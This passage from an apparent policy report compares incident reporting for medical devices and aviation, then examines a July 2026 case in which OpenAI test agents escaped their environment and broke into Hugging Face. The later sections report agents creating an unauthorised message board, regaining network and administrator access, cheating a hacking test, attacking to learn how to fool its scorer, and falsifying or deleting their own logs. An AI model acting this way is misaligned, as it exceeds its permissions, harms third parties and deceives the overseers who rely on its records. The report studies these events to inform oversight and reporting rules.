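Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) together accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, not from customer complaints it had held back. Honda and Tesla gave similar explanations for their own missing or late reports. If Becton Dickinson's account is right, the inspection was a success, because the FDA might never have received these reports without it. But the company had the service records the whole time, and the regulation counts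 information from any source.

Late reports also tend to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for roughly 42,000 of the late reports in the study, or 7%. Its manufacturer filed other reports on time throughout, but submitted all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. The on-time reports would have given the FDA little reason to suspect a backlog. Journalists at the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports on its breathing machines before notifying the FDA. The company recalled more than 15 million of the machines in 2021 because the foam inside was breaking down.

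Everhart and colleagues could not tell why companies reported late. Some may have been withholding bad news, and others may have been checking facts. The study probably also understates late reporting. It relies on dates that the manufacturers supplied, and a company can enter a later date to make its report appear on time. MAUDE does not mark which events fell under the five-day deadline, so the study counts a report filed after three weeks as on time even if that deadline applied. The study also does not measure how many events went unreported, because it includes only reports that companies filed.

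The researchers proposed modest remedies. The FDA could require the date of notice on the electronic form, send warning letters, and publish a list of the companies with the most late reports. They argued that the deadline is feasible because most reports arrive within 30 days.

### Reports on AI-enabled devices

By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use artificial intelligence, such as software that reads scans or predicts which patients will deteriorate. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023, little more than one per device over 14 years.

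Two products account for 63% of the 943 reports. One is a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies bacteria and other microbes, and most of its 319 reports describe a wrong identification. The other is DarioHealth's blood glucose meter, which works with a phone app and has 275 reports, many attributed to user error, such as testing with expired strips. The paper's claim that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports conflicts with its own table. The four largest product categories contain 776 reports, or 82%, so no four devices can have produced more than that.

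Neither product is necessarily worse than the rest. As Babic and colleagues point out, MAUDE does not record how often anyone uses a device, and the two companies may be more diligent about reporting. A hospital platform for monitoring patients' heart rhythms had only two reports, but both said it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

An earlier count of standalone medical software found even less. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* identified 215 reports on such software, from 38 manufacturers, among 5.1 million reports on all devices between 2015 and 2019. That is about one in 24,000, although the count excludes software built into a larger machine.

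The reports that do exist are often uninformative. None of the 943 includes the location of the event, and 32% have no date, compared with 22% for devices in general. The event types can also be misleading. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the Dario meter, but according to both reports, there was no sign the meter was to blame. In another report, a heart-scan analysis missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer recorded this as an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software.

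Filling in the form more carefully would fix some of this, but the form was designed for a device that breaks, such as a stapler that jams while a surgeon is using it on one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but a form that covers a single case can't show this.

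The same applies to a model that performs worse on some patients than on others. If it misses 5% of cancers in one group and 15% in another, each missed cancer looks like an ordinary error. The difference appears only when someone counts all the cancers in both groups, and the reporting form has no place for that count. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, sorted MAUDE reports using a standard list of device problems with 27 top-level categories. One category covers software, including AI, so a manufacturer can use it to report that the software failed, but not which patients it fails more often.

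A device's performance can also decline after it goes on sale, even if the device itself doesn't change. A hospital may start using a triage tool on sicker patients than the ones in its training data, or the link between symptoms and disease may differ in a new region. Nobody has to report either change. And if a tool is merely useless, doctors may stop looking at it without telling the manufacturer.

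With diagnostic software, it is possible that nobody has the full record. The manufacturer knows what its model predicted, while the hospital learns months later which patients were ill. A stricter duty on the manufacturer to report what it knows would not be enough, because someone would first have to combine the two sets of data. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on changes in training data, changes in how hospitals use the device, and its performance in different groups of patients.

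### What the FDA has changed since

Summary reporting continues in a narrower form. Since August 2018, manufacturers of eligible devices have been able to report malfunctions in quarterly batches without applying for an exemption. The summaries appear in MAUDE, and companies may not use them for deaths or serious injuries, which corrects the worst feature of the old programme. But KFF Health News found that 87% of device types were eligible, including heart valves and cardiac stents. One entry can still represent many malfunctions, so counting entries understates the total.

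In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single database for reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. The agency scheduled MAUDE to move into the new system in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) describes faster publication and better tools for analysis, but says the launch does not change companies' reporting duties. The public may see reports sooner after the FDA receives them, but a manufacturer can still take eight months to send one.

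The FDA has also long wanted to rely less on manufacturers. Shuren wrote in 2019 that the future lay in active surveillance, in which the agency searches health records for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports. He said work on such a system had begun in 2012. The system could also detect an algorithm that fails one group of patients more often, since health records include the eventual diagnosis. In 2025, an editorial published alongside the lateness study still called for support to build the system.

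The FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include new guidance on AI, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that a senator had released draft legislation to give the agency new powers over AI. Neither the planned guidance nor the draft legislation has yet changed what a manufacturer must report.

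## Aviation: flight recorders, confidential reports and independent investigators

The FDA learns about a faulty device mostly from the company that made it, whereas after an air accident government investigators take the recorders and the wreckage and write the account themselves. This is one reason why advocates of mandatory AI incident reporting often cite aviation as the model. The American system has four parts: a duty to report accidents and certain dangerous events immediately, recorders that the airline cannot edit, a confidential channel for reporting near misses, and an investigator separate from the regulator. All four existed when Boeing misled its regulator about the 737 MAX, and when two aircraft collided near Washington in January 2025 after years of recorded close encounters.

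### Events that operators must report

In the US, eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available" after an accident. An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged.

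The same duty covers a list of serious incidents, even if nobody is hurt. They include an in-flight fire, a flight-control failure, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and a collision warning that the pilots had to obey to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. The United States thus requires reports of some near misses in the air by naming them in the rule. A medical device maker has to judge whether a malfunction would be likely to hurt someone if it happened again, which gives it more room to decide that it doesn't have to report.

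The first notice briefly gives the aircraft, the place, the number of people hurt and whatever else the operator knows. After an accident, the operator must file a written report within ten days, with a statement from every crew member who is fit to write one. After a listed incident, it files a report only if the NTSB asks. An airline's first notice only has to alert investigators so they can start work, but Cruise's one-day report had to explain the crash, and a paralegal who did not know the main fact wrote it.

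The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires individuals as well as companies to report. A pilot, controller or engineer must report a listed event within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and the employer must tell the authority within 72 hours of learning of it. A report can therefore take six days to arrive, though a separate regulation requires immediate notice of accidents and serious incidents. A companion regulation from 2015 lists the reportable events, according to SKYbrary's guide *Regulation 376/2014*. Because employees have a personal duty to report, a manager cannot avoid learning of an event simply by not asking.

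### Recorders and the duty to preserve them

An airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder in housings built to survive a crash. The airline does not choose what the recorders capture on a given day. After an accident or a listed incident, it must preserve the recordings and the wreckage until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. It may move wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public. The airline must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the event. In San Francisco, by contrast, police let Cruise take away the most important piece of evidence in exchange for a 14-second clip.

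The Washington collision shows what a recorder can add. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Homendy (2026) presented the board's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The tower controller had told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to another runway and, 17 seconds before impact, had told them to pass behind it. The helicopter's recorder showed that the word "circling" never came through, and that someone on board had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, blocking the words "pass behind that". From the tower's tape alone, the crew would seem to have ignored a clear instruction.

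A protected recorder and a preservation duty make it much harder for a company to claim that it has no record of an accident, but they do not guarantee that the evidence survives. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the voice recorder, which held only two hours of sound, recorded over the event because nobody stopped it in time.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes to NASA

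On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) describes the crash as the origin of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began work in April 1976.

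The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, pays for the scheme but asked NASA to run it because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts then remove anything else that could identify the people involved. According to NASA, the analysts are not allowed to hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

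FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what a reporter gets in return. The agency does not use the reports in enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still put a finding on the pilot's record, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the pilot produces the receipt and meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
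- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. Without this limit, a pilot could gain immunity for a crash by reporting it. The immunity applies only to individuals and does not reduce an airline's own penalties.

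NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and usually receives over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. It also issued 36 alerts that month to organisations able to fix a hazard.

These numbers do not measure how often anything happens. People choose whether to report, and a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to report than one who merely saw something odd. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports, and FAA's *Business Rules* says that fewer than 20% of them enter the database. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says that people wrongly treat the database as statistically valid. If reports about one airport double, the airport may have become more dangerous, or its pilots may have become more willing to report. ASRS is much better at revealing that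 a hazard exists, which TWA's pilots needed to know in 1974.

### An investigator outside the regulator

The FAA certifies aircraft and directs traffic, so an honest account of an accident may have to blame the FAA. The NTSB has no such conflict of interest. Its probable cause for the Washington collision begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, a finding the FAA would be unlikely to make about itself. According to Homendy, the FAA also repeatedly failed to hand over information it had agreed to provide, or gave incomplete answers, which suggests that government agencies, like companies, can be selective about the evidence they disclose.

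The drawback of the NTSB's independence is that it can recommend changes but cannot order them. After a 2019 collision between two sightseeing planes in Alaska, it asked the FAA to require better traffic displays on air tours. The FAA replied in November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, that its existing rules were adequate. The recommendation would not have covered the American Airlines jet in that collision, but in the NTSB's simulation, similar equipment would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, instead of about 20.

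Federal law also keeps the NTSB board's own reports out of civil suits for damages, on the theory that companies and crews will speak more freely if nobody can read the board's conclusions to a jury. Courts can still admit the investigators' factual reports, and injured people can build a case from other evidence.

### The party system and Tesla's removal

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, so it makes the manufacturer and the operator *parties* to an investigation. They supply engineers who know the product, and they see the evidence as it comes in. A company could use this access to publicize its own account first, so each party signs an agreement not to release information from the investigation. Until the final report, only the NTSB may release information, and it releases only verified facts.

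The NTSB uses the same party system for road crashes, and it removed Tesla from an investigation in 2018. On 23 March that year, Walter Huang died when his Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Tesla became a party to the investigation and soon began making public statements. On 6 April the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and reminded him that the company had already broken the party rules once by releasing crash data. Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April Tesla issued another statement without telling the NTSB. In its letter removing Tesla, the NTSB (2018) called this statement incomplete and speculative about the cause of the crash.

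Tesla and the NTSB disagreed about who had ended the arrangement. Sumwalt told Musk on 11 April that the NTSB was removing Tesla from the investigation. Late that night, Tesla announced that it had withdrawn. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) described the announcement as an attempt to pre-empt the removal. Tesla said it withdrew because the agreement barred it from telling the public about Autopilot, "a requirement which we believe fundamentally affects public safety negatively" (*NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*, Business Insurance).

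Tesla had a point about delay. The NTSB took almost two years to publish its conclusions, while thousands of people were using Autopilot. But the company had publicly blamed the driver rather than trying to warn users of a fault. The NTSB eventually found that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier and that Huang, probably distracted by a game on his phone, had not reacted. Tesla was right that he had been inattentive, but that was only part of the cause.

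Removal is a mild penalty that also deprives investigators of help from the company's engineers. The NTSB can still subpoena evidence. It kept Tesla as a party to two other investigations, into a crash in Culver City and a battery fire near Lake Forest.

### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

Reporting rules and recorders produce evidence after something has gone wrong, but Boeing's deception about how much training pilots would need began two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

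The facts come from the agreement Boeing signed with the Department of Justice (2021) to defer a criminal charge. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and these tended to push its nose up in one extreme manoeuvre. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down automatically. In 2015 Boeing told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides on pilot training, that MCAS could activate only in that manoeuvre, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Boeing later widened the range to Mach 0.2 to 0.8, which includes the speeds used around take-off and landing.

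Boeing disclosed the change to the FAA staff who judge whether an aircraft is airworthy, but not to the training group, which had separate managers. Similarly, Cruise's full video reached some agencies but not others. Both companies could truthfully say that they had told the government.

Boeing badly wanted the training group to settle for "Level B", a course that a pilot can finish on a tablet in a few hours. The alternative was time in a full-flight simulator, which would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines. The group provisionally chose Level B in August 2016, and then:

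| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2016 | Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX finds MCAS working at low speed in a simulator, and messages a colleague: "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" |
| 22 November 2016 | He asks the training group to delete MCAS from its report, on the ground that it works only outside normal flight |
| 17 January 2017 | He repeats the request |
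| 5 July 2017 | The group publishes the report with Level B training and no mention of MCAS |
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes, killing 157 people |

The word "unknowingly" matters because he had given the original description in good faith, as his colleague pointed out in reply. According to the agreed facts, the deception was the failure to correct that description.

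The training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing then looked into what its staff had told the group, and said in a presentation that the two sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. That was true, but Boeing left out the chat messages and the fact that the group had agreed on the basis of outdated information. According to the agreed facts, the deception lasted until at least about December 2018. The United States grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash.

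Boeing's $2.51 billion agreement included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of the 346 dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total (AIN, 2021). In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the training group, according to a Department of Justice filing, but the judge rejected the deal. PBS reported that the department reached a new deal in 2025 that let the company avoid prosecution. That November the judge dropped the case at the prosecutors' request but made clear that he disagreed (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

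Boeing therefore admitted the facts but has not been convicted. The only jury to hear the criminal allegations acquitted the company's former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. He had not signed Boeing's agreement with prosecutors, and its account of his intentions is not a court finding.

### The close encounters near Washington

Nobody had hidden the danger before the Washington collision. The NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft at Reagan National from October 2021 to December 2024, or about one for every 60 commercial take-offs and landings (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

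Several systems had recorded the problem, and they gave very different impressions of its size:

| Source | Period | What it counted | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls with helicopters | 1.5 |
| Radar | January 2018 to February 2025 | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airliner | 5.6 |
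| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | April 2023 to March 2025 | Instructions to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | 15 |
| FAA risk-detection software | October 2021 to December 2024 | Aircraft within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The rows use different definitions, so they can't be used to calculate a reporting rate. The radar average also implies 62 months of data, although the stated period is 86 months. Still, anyone relying on voluntary reports would have thought these encounters were occasional, when the software was logging about 13 a day.

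The FAA had, or could have obtained, all of this information. Its software also produced 874 more detailed reports on the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. Homendy says they looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. That was the wrong test for this airport because controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, so two aircraft could pass dangerously close without anyone breaking a rule.

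After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. They later asked the FAA to mark danger spots, or "hotspots", on the pilots' chart, but the agency refused because that term was used for ground traffic. The FAA removed the stretch of route from its charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision and three days after the NTSB publicly called for closing it.

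The warnings also did not reach the people flying. When a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggers an alert in an airliner, the helicopter's crew gets no alert, and the FAA had no established process for telling its operator afterwards. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that it had been involved in such an alert. The Army collected no flight data that would have shown how often its helicopters flew above the route's height limit, and its brigade had no reports of near collisions on file. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could not see the FAA's radar data. CBS News later worked out from FAA data that PSA's flights had been in a close encounter about four times a week.

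The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and to publish a database of them. The FDA's stapler reports are a reason to publish it.

### Which parts would be hard to copy

Flight recorders work because every airliner carries a physical box that records standard measurements and that investigators can recover. A robotaxi could carry one too, but for an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, the record is a set of logs that the developer designs, stores and can delete. A duty to preserve them would protect only what the developer had chosen to log.

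Full investigations are feasible because accidents are rare. Broderick, in *Aviation Safety's Toughest Challenge*, reports eight fatal accidents involving commercial jets and turboprops worldwide in 2025. The NTSB took about a year to complete its report on one of them. The FDA receives too many device reports for investigators to give more than a tiny fraction of them the same attention.

Aviation also has a treaty, the Chicago Convention. Under its Annex 13, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built or registered, or where its operator is based, may take part. American investigators could therefore join the Indonesian and Ethiopian inquiries into the 737 MAX crashes. No comparable treaty gives a country access to the records of a foreign AI developer whose model has caused harm there.

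The list of reportable events and the confidential channel depend much less on any of this, and NASA already runs a similar scheme for railways. But the ASRS works partly because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and so has something to offer in return for a report. A software engineer usually has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear their employer. A regulator's promise not to punish doesn't protect them from that employer.

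## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An *agent* is a running copy of an AI model that uses software tools to work through a long task on its own. OpenAI had given these agents ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what they could do. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, private code and a limited amount of internal data.

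OpenAI kept the record of what its agents had done and decided how much of it to release. No outside investigator took custody of the evidence, whereas the NTSB does so after an air accident. Probably no law required a report. Mission Local reported that a California official said the breach fell below the state's threshold, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the main model.

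### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the behaviour back to May. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, and left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, gradually turning an internal system for distributing software into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May some agents had also found a way onto the internet. Twice that month, agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, though OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

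OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. They worked out that agents were using the software system as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
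- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the system and caused an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and told the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had internet access again and a new message board.

According to the report, the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board. But responders had identified it eight days earlier. Cruise had a similar problem in 2023, when the paralegal writing its federal report did not know what many of his colleagues knew. If a reporting deadline runs from when "the company" learns of an incident, the rule needs to specify whose knowledge counts.

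OpenAI published a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. Its 16-entry timeline omits the alert of 27 June. The omission is significant because the alert was the clearest occasion on which staff understood what was happening and let it continue. The shorter account is franker about some early signals, which it says "should have" triggered an earlier response. The technical report says only that they "could have".

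### How the public account grew

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and informed law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

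On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems started a new investigation. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two. It also told OpenAI that it had found one of OpenAI's server names during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

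OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, one day after making the connection, while Cruise took a month to put the dragging in a written report. But OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, since the victim had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, and had OpenAI's server name in its files. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of what it would do about a breach that no outsider had noticed.

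The story then came out in instalments:

| Date | Who | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system broke in, model unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and on a more capable "pre-release" one |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The second model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the agents had used four accounts on four other services |
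| 29 July | OpenAI | Outside firms were helping with the review |
| 5 August | OpenAI | Agents had been leaving each other messages since May and had caused the July outage |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen warning signs in late May and on 27 June |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | About 1,200 agents had communicated, about 700 had joined the attack, and some had altered their own logs |

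In late July, Hugging Face, the victim, gave a much fuller account of the breach than OpenAI did. It published a detailed technical timeline on 28 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the timeline's 23 pages with the seven points that OpenAI added to its announcement. OpenAI had contributed to the Hugging Face document, however, and was still working out what had happened. It gave more detail on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported from the talk that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem after the July outage.

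Several statements in the July posts by OpenAI (2026) were accurate but gave a milder impression than the full facts would have. The first post said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did so six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it, and did not at first connect the activity to the attack. The post also described "a combination" of models and named GPT-5.6 Sol first, although outside investigators later attributed about 95% of the agents to the prototype.

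The same post gave the number of models as two, which is still correct, but did not give the number of agents. Few readers would have guessed from it that about 700 agents had taken part. Hugging Face had used the word "swarm" from the beginning.

On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. According to its August report, a different model had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. This model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. It had not attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not intend to release it either, so the July statement was accurate. But readers looking for reassurance about Astra would also have wanted to know about the 19 July incident.

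OpenAI's first post wrongly said that all the evidence suggested the models were looking for solutions to the test. The outside investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had fairly labelled its findings preliminary, and early reports from any deployer will contain mistakes like this. A regulator that received only the first report would not have known about the motive, the number of agents or the warnings in May and June.

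### The terms of the outside investigation

At the end of July OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work. They set out their terms in detail in their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

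| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days in three visits, after an initial plan for two days |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test |
| Excluded | OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes |
| Evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and conversations with nine researchers |
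| Not available | The prototype itself, and direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |

The agreed review period was 18 days, though virtually all of the transcripts the firms read came from 7 to 13 July. News reports often give a shorter period. For example, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says OpenAI asked the firms to look only at that week.

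OpenAI told the investigators that it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the software system that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date. The investigators could not check the start date because that question was out of scope. Starting on 26 June is defensible for a study of the attack, but it leaves out the sighting in late May.

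The limits on subject matter were more important than the dates. The alert of 27 June and the response of 5 July both fall within the 18 days, but none of the seven questions covers how OpenAI's staff handled them. Starting the period in May would have changed little unless the questions had changed too.

OpenAI described the May events itself in August, so it did not use the investigation's scope to keep them secret. But the scope left OpenAI's account of those events unchecked. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

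The investigators state at the top of their report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the prototype. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. They also changed emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. OpenAI had the final say over what the investigators could publish, whereas the NTSB restricts what a manufacturer may say during an investigation.

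### How much of the attack the transcripts covered

A *transcript* is the log of one agent's run, including its actions and the reasoning it wrote down. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could not tell how much of the attack these transcripts covered.

On the second visit, they estimated how much of the attack on Hugging Face appeared in the transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and they traced only three of these to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the transcripts contained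 perhaps 30% of the attack.

Nothing indicates that OpenAI picked flattering transcripts, and a search for intrusion steps would be unlikely to produce them. On 3 August the investigators had proposed a broader set of data, but said they could work with the existing set if they explained its limits. OpenAI chose to keep the existing set because assembling everything would have taken much longer. It changed its decision after confirming how much was missing.

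For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board in the relevant week, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six of the other seven. They concluded that the transcripts now contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

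Increasing the number of transcripts from 80 to about 285 still left out most of the attack, which is consistent with Farina and colleagues' laboratory findings on asking for a few more items. Using a simple rule to choose the transcripts brought in nearly all of it.

Like capture–recapture, the test compares two lists, but OpenAI supplied both, so the message board is weaker than an independent second source. The test would also miss any agent that took part without using the board, though the investigators' searches suggest that most of the relevant communication took place there.

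Kahn (2026) asks in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. The investigators say that some activity was lost when the agents' working environments reset themselves, and that some transcripts seem to stop early for reasons they do not know. Neither shows that anyone at OpenAI threw evidence away, but a duty to preserve the logs would at least have required the company to account for the gap.

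### Logs that the agents had altered

The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts. At least 96, or about 7%, recorded commands or results that differed from the actual ones.

The agents did this to pass the test. Many had cheated to get the answers, and their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

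The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique. The true number is probably above 96, since the automated search missed some, including one by the agent that started the main message board. More skilful tampering would also have been harder to find. Some agents tried to delete earlier parts of their logs. The investigators found no case in which this worked before 13 July, but agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure in the following week, which was outside the agreed period. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the agents could probably have edited it.

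An AI agent that can alter its own log creates a new problem for incident reporting. With Cruise's video and Tesla's crash data, the question was whether the company would hand over what it had, and nobody suspected the car of altering the file. An agent could mislead its deployer, which would then pass false entries to a regulator in good faith. A duty to preserve records would not correct those entries. The log therefore needs to be protected from tampering by the agent, as a flight recorder is protected from tampering by the airline.

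The investigators could detect the tampering because the agents had left other traces. The log recorded the steps the agents took to set up false entries, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing in their reasoning, which they showed little interest in falsifying. A future model might be more careful. Hugging Face's records provided another check on the attack, but an imperfect one, because the agents had also broken into its systems.

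An accurate log is of limited use if nobody can read it. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had AI agents read them and report back. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one transcript showed an agent submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

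Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, later wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Kahn takes this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat by having AI models monitor other models' reasoning. Greenblatt's experience is also a warning to regulators, who would have fewer staff familiar with such logs and might not get $400,000 of free computing to analyze them.

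### What OpenAI knew, and when

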